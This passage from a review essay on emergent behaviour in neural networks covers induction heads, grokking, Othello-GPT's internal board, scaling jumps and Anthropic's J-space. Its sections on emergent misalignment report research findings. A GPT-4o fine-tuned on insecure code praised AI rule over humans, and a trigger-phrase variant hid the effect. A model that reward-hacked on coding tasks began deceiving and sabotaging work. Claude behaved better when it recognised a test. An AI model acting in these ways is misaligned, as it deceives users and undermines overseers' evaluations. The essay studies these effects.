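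The later head is the induction head. The circuit works even on repeated sequences of random tokens, so it is not a memorised list of word pairs. It can also make some predictions worse. In a passage from *Harry Potter*, the model became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs" when the heads formed, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

In models with at least two layers, in-context learning improved abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The in-context learning score rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed roughly constant. A score of 0.4 means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss showed a small bump. One-layer models developed neither the heads nor much in-context learning.

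To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single head could combine information about a token and the one before it. With this change, in-context learning appeared in one-layer models and appeared earlier in larger ones. They also removed individual heads from trained models and found that, in small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads.

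The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues did no removal experiments on their full-scale models and had only 15 snapshots of their training. Learning to combine information across layers might have produced induction heads and other mechanisms for in-context learning at the same time. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that induction heads are distinct from but correlated with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. A correlation between induction heads and in-context learning could therefore partly reflect function-vector heads.

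The timing also depends on the training data. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that longer contexts slow the formation of induction heads. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that, in a language model with 3 million parameters, giving certain tokens more or less weight in the loss could accelerate, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads.

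The change is probably abrupt because each of the two heads makes the other more useful. Information about the previous token is of little use for copying until a later head uses it, and the later head has nothing to match until an earlier head supplies that information. The weights w₁ and w₂ in the linear network depend on each other in a similar way, since each grows at a rate proportional to the other. This is only an analogy, because attention heads are much more complicated than single weights.

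### Abrupt behaviour and abrupt internal change

A jump in performance does not reveal whether the network's internal structure changed at the same time. In the deep linear network, the hidden activity for each mode grows as √a, so the representation changes in the same stages as the output. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the heads and the ability also appeared together, as far as the snapshots can show. In the modular-addition network, by contrast, most of the circuit had formed before the test loss moved. (Jumps between models of different size are a separate question, because each of those models has its own training run.)

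Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied small transformers that learned algorithmic tasks after a long plateau in loss. During the plateau, the models often found part of the solution, but repeated themselves in their outputs and had almost the same hidden states for different tokens. Meanwhile, their attention slowly shifted towards the right positions. Intervening directly on attention significantly changed the length of the plateau, so this gradual shift at least partly caused the later jump. Gopalani and Hu also found repetitive outputs and near-identical hidden states early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models.

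*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that in grokking, the representation improves slowly throughout training, while the readout, which turns the representation into an answer, stays biased towards the training examples until the representation is good enough to generalize. This revises the account of grokking as a sudden switch from lazy to rich training.

Researchers still dispute whether grokking is a phase transition, like the freezing of water. In physics, a phase transition becomes sharper as the system grows, but a smooth crossover does not. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) therefore proposes varying the size of the system, tracking a property of the representation, and checking whether the results rule out a smooth crossover. The choice of score can also affect how abrupt the change looks. *To Grok Grokking* points out that in regression the loss typically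 declines smoothly, without a clear plateau, and Kumar and colleagues warn that a threshold for counting regression answers as correct can produce a misleading accuracy curve.

Researchers might in principle use internal measures that change smoothly to anticipate a jump. But Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only after analysing the finished network and learning which five frequencies to look for. Even with those measures, they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

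## Do internal structures that nobody specified cause behaviour that nobody specified?

The designers of networks that learn modular addition specified the sums to compute, but not the circuit that computes them. It is harder to show that an unspecified structure causes behaviour that was also unspecified. Researchers have to find the structure, change it, and see the behaviour change as they predicted. They also have to check that neither the structure nor the behaviour was a training target. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents had taken collective action in July that nobody had requested, but behaviour alone does not identify an internal cause.

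### Reading a variable and changing it

Researchers often look for a structure with probes, but even an accurate probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe recovers. Suppose a layer has two hidden units with activities h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and the output is 3h₁. A probe can recover x₂ perfectly, although x₂ has no effect on the output. A probe with its own hidden layer could even recover the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂, which the network never computes.

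An intervention changes the activity inside a network while it is running, and the later layers then compute from the changed activity. Researchers can set a unit to zero (ablation), add a vector to the activity (steering), or replace one feature with another. Olsson and colleagues intervened when they removed induction heads, as did Lindsey and colleagues when they replaced the features for Texas with those for California.

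Interventions can mislead too. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in almost all the examples used to train the probe, the probe for x₂ may give equal weight to both units. Pushing the activity along the probe's direction then changes h₁ as well as h₂, so the output changes and the network appears to use x₂. A large push can also produce activity that never occurs in normal operation. The evidence is better when an intervention produces a specific answer that the researchers predicted and equally large changes in other directions do not.

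### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a sequence of symbols, each standing for one of the 60 squares where players can place a disc. It received no board, rules or information about which squares are neighbours.

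In new games, the move it rated most probable was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network without any game that began with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. (These figures count only the top prediction. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during a game and reaches 7.1% by move 58.)

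Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. They also trained a second network on about 110,000 championship games. The table gives the lowest error rate of any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| With a hidden layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Even random weights preserve some information about which moves have occurred. But the second probe's extra power barely helped with the untrained network, so the probe was not simply computing the board state itself.

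Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler explanation. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe for these categories reached 99.6% accuracy, while one for black and white never exceeded 75%. Working out a disc's colour from these categories is another case of exclusive-or, because a disc is black if it is "mine" and black is about to move, or if it is "yours" and white is about to move. A linear probe cannot compute this, but a probe with a hidden layer can.

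The result also holds in other networks. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) could read the board linearly even from an Othello-GPT with a single layer, in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the finding to seven language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, with accuracies of up to 99%.

### Changing the board

To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues took a partial game, chose one square, and adjusted the network's activity until the probe gave a different state for that square. The next layer tended to undo part of the change, so they repeated the adjustment in each later layer. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N most probable moves and counted every move wrongly included or left out.

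The network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it, when judged against the altered board. Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

Nanda and colleagues achieved the same effect by adding a vector. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the activity in every layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 errors. This is strong evidence because each intervention produced the particular set of moves that were legal on the altered board.

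Othello-GPT was not trained to represent the board, so its internal board is a structure that nobody specified, and it has a predictable effect. But the network's ordinary behaviour was close to what its designers specified, since every training game consisted of legal moves. The best candidate for unspecified behaviour is its response to impossible boards, where it predicted moves that would be legal even though no training game could have contained those positions. It did so only because researchers had altered its activity, so this is evidence about how the network works more than an example of something it does by itself.

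### Many local rules

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found that the network relies on many separate rules for capturing discs, each of which covers a small part of the board. A programmer might instead write one rule and apply it from every square in all eight directions. One of the network's rules works roughly as follows: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule makes a mistake if B4 or C4 is not the opponent's, and later layers then have to correct it.

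Other units detect patterns that make a move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and Lin and colleagues found units in three middle layers that detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Switching off a pattern unit in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5 percentage points and hardly changed the probabilities for other squares. The small effect suggests that several units contribute to each move.

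In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search by fitting each unit's activity with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. The trees fitted 913 of the 2,048 units in layer 5 well. To test them, the researchers switched off the units for one pattern that makes a square legal, then compared positions with that pattern to positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. Away from the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with the first pattern and 8% of those with a different one. The units therefore have the specific effects that their trees predict, but the move remained fairly probable in most positions, so the network must have other ways to find it.

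Some of these other ways may not need the full board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layers at which the complete board and the legal moves first became readable. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes became readable first, and more often towards the end, when most squares are full and an empty square is more likely to be legal. Changing the network's internal board still changed the predicted moves in these late positions, with only 0.112 errors on average. The network seems to combine the board with simpler shortcuts.

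A network can follow local rules and still represent the board, because some of the rules compute the board and others read it. Local rules may also be close to the best available method. A commenter on Lin and colleagues' post pointed out that the obvious procedure updates the board one move at a time, for up to 60 moves, but the network has only eight layers. The network also cannot start from the board it computed for the previous move, because that board is complete only in a layer too late to help. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, a 2025 paper on definitions, treats Othello-GPT as a network whose internal model explains only part of its behaviour.

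### Does the board help with anything else?

If a network has a general model of the board, that model should also help it learn other Othello tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by fine-tuning Othello networks (training them further) on small datasets. Each dataset gave every board a random label of 0 or 1. A network that organises what it learns by board should predict the same label for any two move sequences that lead to the same board, and often different labels for different boards.

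The trained transformer scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike, almost the same as a transformer with no training on Othello games (0.71). It scored 0.62 for distinguishing between different boards, while the other transformer scored 0.84. The trained network often grouped together different boards that allowed the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned another type of network to draw the board, it made mistakes, but the boards it drew often still had the right set of legal moves.

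This fits the training. Two boards with the same legal moves require the same prediction, so the loss gives no direct reason to keep them apart, although the difference may matter after later moves. The interventions show that the board affects legal-move predictions in a network whose weights stay fixed, while Vafa and colleagues tested what carries over to new learning. A probe can't answer that question, because several different descriptions of the game may all be readable from the same activity. (Whether such a board counts as a coarse-graining is a further question.)

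The choice of training games also matters. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and others on a network trained on championship games. The network sometimes predicted a move after one sequence but not after another that led to the same board. Replacing a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. Random games cover a much wider range of positions, which may make a network more likely to learn a usable representation of the board.

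Cao and colleagues also probed Othello-GPT for illegal moves and could distinguish between placing a disc on an occupied square, failing to trap any discs, and moving out of turn. They have not yet altered the model's internal activity to cause a particular kind of illegal move, so this shows only that the information is present.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

Emergent misalignment is a clearer example of unspecified behaviour. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. When the researchers asked the model about subjects other than programming, it sometimes praised the idea of AI ruling over humans or gave dangerous advice.

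About 20% of its answers to eight questions chosen to show the effect were misaligned (clearly harmful or hostile to people), compared with almost none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions. The version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports rates of up to about 50% in some models. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

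Betley and colleagues used several controls to narrow down the cause:

- Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so training on code was not enough.
- Insecure code did not produce it either when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security.
- A model fine-tuned to accept harmful requests accepted more of them than the insecure-code model did, but gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions.
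- A model fine-tuned to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present.

In the control with the security class, the assistant's code was the same and only the apparent reason for writing it had changed. The behaviour that spread to other subjects therefore depended on the context of the code as well as the code itself. The trigger experiment shows how easily ordinary testing could miss such a change in behaviour.

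### Persona features

In June 2025, Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the internal cause. They used an additional network, similar to the one Lindsey and colleagues used, to compare GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning. Several features had become more active, and they called the most influential one the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to the words of morally dubious characters.

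They then increased the feature's activity in the original model, which produced misaligned answers, and reduced it in the misaligned models, which made such answers less common. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also largely restored normal behaviour. In separate work on open models, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found one direction in a misaligned model's activity and removed it from models fine-tuned on different data. This reduced misalignment in those models as well, which makes it less likely that the direction was peculiar to one dataset.

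A plausible explanation follows from back-propagation. A feature that represents a malicious speaker raises the probability of flawed code in all 6,000 examples, so nearly every example changes the weights to use that feature more. Learning when to write flawed code without changing other behaviour would require more specific changes. The later layers also use this feature when the subject is not code, so those answers change too. Hinton and colleagues' network generalised from chimpanzees to gorillas for a similar reason. Soligo, Turner and colleagues later reported that the general change was easier to learn than a narrow one, and that they could obtain the narrow one only by penalising changes on other subjects.

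*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes the effect as erosion of the model's earlier safety training. The two accounts are partly compatible, since safety training may have suppressed the persona that fine-tuning brings back. But erosion alone does not easily explain why the model trained to accept harmful requests behaved so differently from the one trained on insecure code.

Of the cases in this section, emergent misalignment comes closest to meeting the whole standard. The fine-tuning data did not specify the harmful answers or the persona feature, and changing the feature changed the answers. But the feature very probably existed before fine-tuning, since the text the model was first trained on contained many villains. The unspecified part was the connection between flawed code and that feature. The feature is also only part of the cause, as most of GPT-4o's answers remained normal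 after fine-tuning. The researchers relied on another language model to judge which answers were misaligned.

The effect also occurs without a specially made dataset of flawed code. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage work. Telling the model during training that this kind of cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider effects, much as requesting the insecure code for a security class had done.

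### A shared workspace in Claude

A persona feature affects answers on many subjects. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) claim that Anthropic's Claude models have a set of representations with similarly wide effects. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain's specialised processes share information through a common workspace with limited capacity. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

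The researchers found these representations with a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A transformer keeps a vector at each position in the text, and every layer adds to it. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in this vector would affect the final vectors at that position and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the vector at the chosen layer and h_final is the vector after the last layer. Multiplying h by J, then applying the model's usual output step, gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. A high score means that the current activity tends to make the model produce that word, now or later. Each word also has a direction in the layer, called its J-lens vector. At any moment, only about 25 of these vectors are noticeably active. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of all such sparse combinations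 of J-lens vectors the J-space.

In one example, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. In the middle layers, the J-lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the activity and left everything else the same. For instance, 5 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would become 0.5 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, swaps of this kind produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

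The "spider" vector might have worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8". To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the vectors for the answers. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, as expected if the model identifies the animal before the number of legs.

### Is the J-space special?

Most of the information about a concept lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues built a full representation of each concept without using the J-lens, then divided it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for 6–7% of the variance in one experiment and 10–15% in another. They then swapped each part separately. In the first experiment, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. A swap succeeded if the new item was among the model's five most probable answers. In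 the second, the model answered two-step questions, and a swap succeeded only if the new answer was the most probable one.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the full representation | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder works mainly by changing the J-space in later layers. But the comparison is not entirely neutral, because the J-lens selects directions by their average effect on the output, so the remainder is likely to contain directions with less effect. Gurnee and colleagues note that some link between the J-lens and the model's words exists by construction.

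Testing the same swap on several tasks avoids much of this problem, because the swap can affect some tasks and not others. The model read a Spanish passage, and the J-lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. Someone using only a probe would have wrongly concluded that the variable affected every task in which it was readable.

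The model can also use information that is absent from the J-space. When it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When it was asked how many characters a line contained, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer.

If the J-space serves flexible reasoning in general, removing its contents should impair tasks that need such reasoning more than tasks that don't. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but hardly changed on multiple-choice tests and sentiment classification. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then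 held the intermediate results.

### From the workspace to unspecified behaviour

Nobody trained Claude to have a shared format of this kind. But training on text rewards abilities like answering two-step questions, so these experiments mostly connect an unspecified structure to specified behaviour.

Two other results bear more directly on unspecified behaviour. In some safety tests, the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had represented the situation as a test. Removing the vectors for these words could bring out malicious behaviour that had not appeared before. If the model had represented the situation as a test, then a representation that nobody specified was making it behave better during the test than it otherwise would have.

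In the other experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" now appeared in the J-space, and removing the new representations undid most of the improvement. The researchers had predicted this improvement from their account of the workspace and intended it to happen.

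The account is still incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether one vector could serve many purposes by swapping, for instance, France's vector for China's in questions about capitals, languages and continents. The predicted answer came first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps of number words failed especially often, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or because its representations of them don't match the J-lens vectors. The J-lens also has vectors only for single-token concepts, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Unlike the brain, a transformer has no obviously separate input processors and no recurrent loops through which a workspace could send information back.

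Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, according to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They included the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory behind the comparison. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the two report that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, and that Anthropic's paper changed partly in response. This exchange probably improved the paper, but it was not an independent replication. *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, where outside researchers can repeat the interventions.

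## Are sudden gains in ability with scale real, or effects of measurement?

Grokking and the formation of induction heads happen within a single network as it trains. Research on emergence with scale compares trained networks of different sizes. The training loss of language models falls smoothly as they grow, roughly as a power of their size, so researchers did not expect performance on particular tasks to jump.

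### The claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of apparent jumps, in which larger models had an ability that extrapolation from smaller ones would not have predicted. Performance stays near chance up to some threshold of scale, then rises well above chance. For example, models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit addition.

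Another case is a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. But Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type, later scored above chance with 540 billion parameters, so a larger model was enough.

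Wei and colleagues did not claim that each ability requires a fixed model size. On 14 tasks, a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while two larger models, Google's LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion), did not. Better training data may explain PaLM's advantage, but nobody had tested each difference between the models separately.

### How a score can create a jump

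Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the score gives credit only if all L tokens are right. If errors are independent, then

accuracy ≈ pᴸ

The table shows this calculation for a ten-token answer. The loss per token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct token.

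| Probability per token | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

The loss falls by a factor of three to five from each row to the next. If it follows a power law in model size, the four models are spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale of size. The step from the second row to the third is not unusual, but accuracy rises from 11% to 60%.

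A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will probably get all 100 questions wrong on a 100-question test, so it appears to lack the ability.

Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, because they usually give full credit if the model assigns the right option the highest probability and none otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and the right option's probability, falls only from 0.30 to 0.20.

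The formula fits the addition scores better than their reputation suggests. If the loss per token follows a power law, −ln(accuracy) should also follow one, whatever the length of the answer. Its values for the three models are 4.61, 2.53 and 0.22. A power law through the first two values predicts an accuracy of about 72% for the largest model, fairly close to the actual 80%. But this calculation was made in hindsight, and it is sensitive to small changes in the scores. If the smallest model's true accuracy were 2% instead of 1%, the prediction would drop to 56%.

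### Changing the score

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3 family models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers showed the familiar jump with scale. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth. When they kept accuracy as the score but used many more test questions, even the smallest models performed above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula predicts.

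"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under two metrics, exact match and the all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade. LaMDA's sudden gains on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the tasks were scored with the Brier score instead.

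"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" deliberately created jumps by changing how models were scored. Small transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually with size, but their scores rose sharply when they had to get several images in a row right.

Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the right answers improved in small models whose accuracy was still near chance. They considered this an incomplete explanation because it gave no way to predict the model size at which accuracy would rise. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some of the reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that language models cannot have such abilities.

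Changing the metric also changes what is being measured. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that answers 2724 when asked for 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. Only one digit is wrong, so the edit distance is small, but the answer is off by 7,000. For someone who needs correct sums, the jump in accuracy is real, even if a smoother metric could have predicted it. The measurement objection is therefore stronger against the claim that such jumps are unpredictable than against the claim that they matter.

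### Jumps under continuous scores

Some jumps remain when answers can earn partial credit. Wei and colleagues found sharp rises under such scores on a few tasks, including one in arithmetic and one in French-to-English translation. The translation result is weak evidence because it uses BLEU, which counts matching runs of up to four words and gives zero if no run of four matches. Schaeffer and colleagues list BLEU among the scores that can create a jump.

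Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pre-training loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on twelve tasks at many points during training. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On four of the tasks (two large multiple-choice exams and two sets of school mathematics problems), performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, then rose. The thresholds for the two exams remained when they measured performance by the Brier score and by the probability the model gave to the right option.

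This explains why size alone is a poor guide, since a smaller model trained for longer can reach the same loss as a larger one. It does not explain why a task becomes possible at a particular loss, and the relationship holds only under fairly narrow conditions. Elhady and colleagues (2025) continued training Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Basque text, with 20% English text included for one version. Both versions ended with almost the same loss on Basque, but the one with English gained eight percentage points on Basque tests between steps 2,000 and 4,000. The Basque-only version never improved in this way, and had lost most of its in-context learning early in training. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* treats this as a direct contradiction of the loss account. That seems too strong, because Du and colleagues limited their claim to models trained on the same data,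 and these two versions were trained on different data.

Gu and colleagues (2025) found a jump with a plausible mechanism. They mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and varied the proportion. Below a critical proportion, the model memorised almost none of the biographies, even after training on each fact thousands of times. They explain this by the model's limited capacity, which training allocates to whatever lowers the loss most. When biographies are rare, using more capacity for web text lowers the loss more than learning them would. As a model grows, further improvement on web text becomes harder, and at some point learning the biographies lowers the loss more. The jump also appeared in the loss on held-out data, so it was not caused by an all-or-nothing score.

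By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp transition in a much larger comparison, which used public results for 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 models on six harder ones. However, these models differed in training data and design as well as size. If ability jumped at a different size in each model family, the combined curve would still look gradual. Pooling results this way is therefore a good test for a threshold shared by all models, but not for jumps within individual families.

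### Different seeds at the same size

Most scaling curves use one training run per size, so they cannot separate the effect of size from chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers at each size, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, with runs that mostly failed in one and runs that mostly succeeded in the other.

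Suppose failed runs score 2% and successful ones 80%. If the share of successful runs rises from 40% to 60% as networks get larger, the average score rises from 33% to 49%, but the most common result jumps from 2% to 80%. A researcher who trains one network per size may see a sharp jump, a smooth climb or even a decline, depending on which runs succeed. Zhao and colleagues found both smooth and abrupt curves among their random seeds.

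The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously, so strict scoring did not create them. In that sense, each network either learned to handle longer sums or did not, though the probability of learning changed gradually with size. Depth also had a real threshold, since single-layer networks never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were, and the successful cluster appeared suddenly once networks were deep enough. The cluster appeared at a smaller size than the one at which most runs succeeded, so the jump in a typical scaling curve can overstate the minimum size an ability needs.

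Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, randomised the top of the network 80 times and continued training each copy on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, runs of the model with half a billion parameters again fell into two clusters, while those of the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around chance or better. Many of the smaller model's failures came from not answering in the multiple-choice format, so the experiment is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning than the exam's subject matter might suggest. The randomised copies also shared most of their original training, so they only approximate independent runs.

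*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) avoids this last problem by using ten full training runs for each of five Pythia model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. It reports that abilities appear abruptly and at random points in training, when a model learns the attention patterns the task requires. If larger models learn those patterns more reliably, a circuit that forms suddenly during training can also produce a jump in ability between model sizes.

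### In-context learning

Many of the original tests placed a few worked examples in the prompt before the question. A sudden gain might therefore reflect better use of examples rather than a new ability at each task. Lu and colleagues (2023) tested this with models from four families on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt or fine-tuning to follow instructions, the models did little better than chance on all but two tasks, one of which depended on memory and the other on grammar. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning explained the apparent emergence of reasoning.

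This would reduce many separate jumps to one underlying ability, in-context learning, and make them less puzzling. But it does not explain how in-context learning improves with scale, and Olsson and colleagues found that it appeared abruptly during training even in small models. The models Lu and colleagues tested are also old. Later models solve much harder reasoning problems, often after further training with reinforcement learning, so the conclusion may not apply to them.

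### Looking inside the network

Gokhale (2023), in *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks*, argued that no performance curve can show whether a sudden gain in ability is real. A new ability requires a change in what the network has learned to compute, which a given score may not detect. Several abilities that appear at different points can produce a smooth average, and a strict score can jump without any new computation. On this view, the only reliable test is to examine the learned representations.

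Gokhale also proposed an explanation for real jumps. He treats each algorithm that a network could carry out as a point, and links two points if training can move between them. A larger network can carry out more algorithms, so it has more points and links. At a critical size, these complete a path from poor algorithms to a good one, much as adding stepping stones at random eventually makes it possible to cross a river, an effect physicists call percolation. A gradual increase in size could therefore have a sudden effect, but the explanation rests on the conjecture that a network's weights always correspond to some such algorithm, and it cannot yet predict the critical size for a real task.

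Yang and colleagues (2025) supply evidence of the kind Gokhale asks for. In models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, they identified a three-stage circuit for abstract rules such as "the first item repeats at the end". Early attention heads turn the items into variables, later heads predict the next variable in the pattern, and a third group turns that variable back into a word. Four versions of GPT-2, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, lacked robust heads of the first kind and performed poorly. This connects a difference in behaviour to a difference in structure. But GPT-2 is also older and had different training data, so its size may not explain the difference.

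*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including vocabulary and word length, and interprets them as a genuine reorganisation. The agreement between measures makes an artefact of one score less likely. But vocabulary and word length describe the text a model produces, so they are only indirect evidence about its internal structure. (Krakauer and colleagues would ask for more than a changed circuit, namely a coarse-grained description that predicts the behaviour.)

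### Predicting a jump

If sudden gains came only from the way ability is scored, a smoother score should make them predictable. In 2023, OpenAI reported some success with this approach, having predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems before training finished. It extrapolated from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computation. It also reported that simple extrapolation failed on a task that requires judging a bet by its odds rather than by how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 did very well.

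To measure the very low success rates of small models that seem to score zero, Shengding Hu and colleagues (2023) let a model attempt each problem until it succeeded. They used these rates to predict the programming score of a model with 2.4 billion parameters, and reported an error of 0.05%. The method requires an automatic way to check answers, and 2.4 billion parameters is small by the standards of commercial models.

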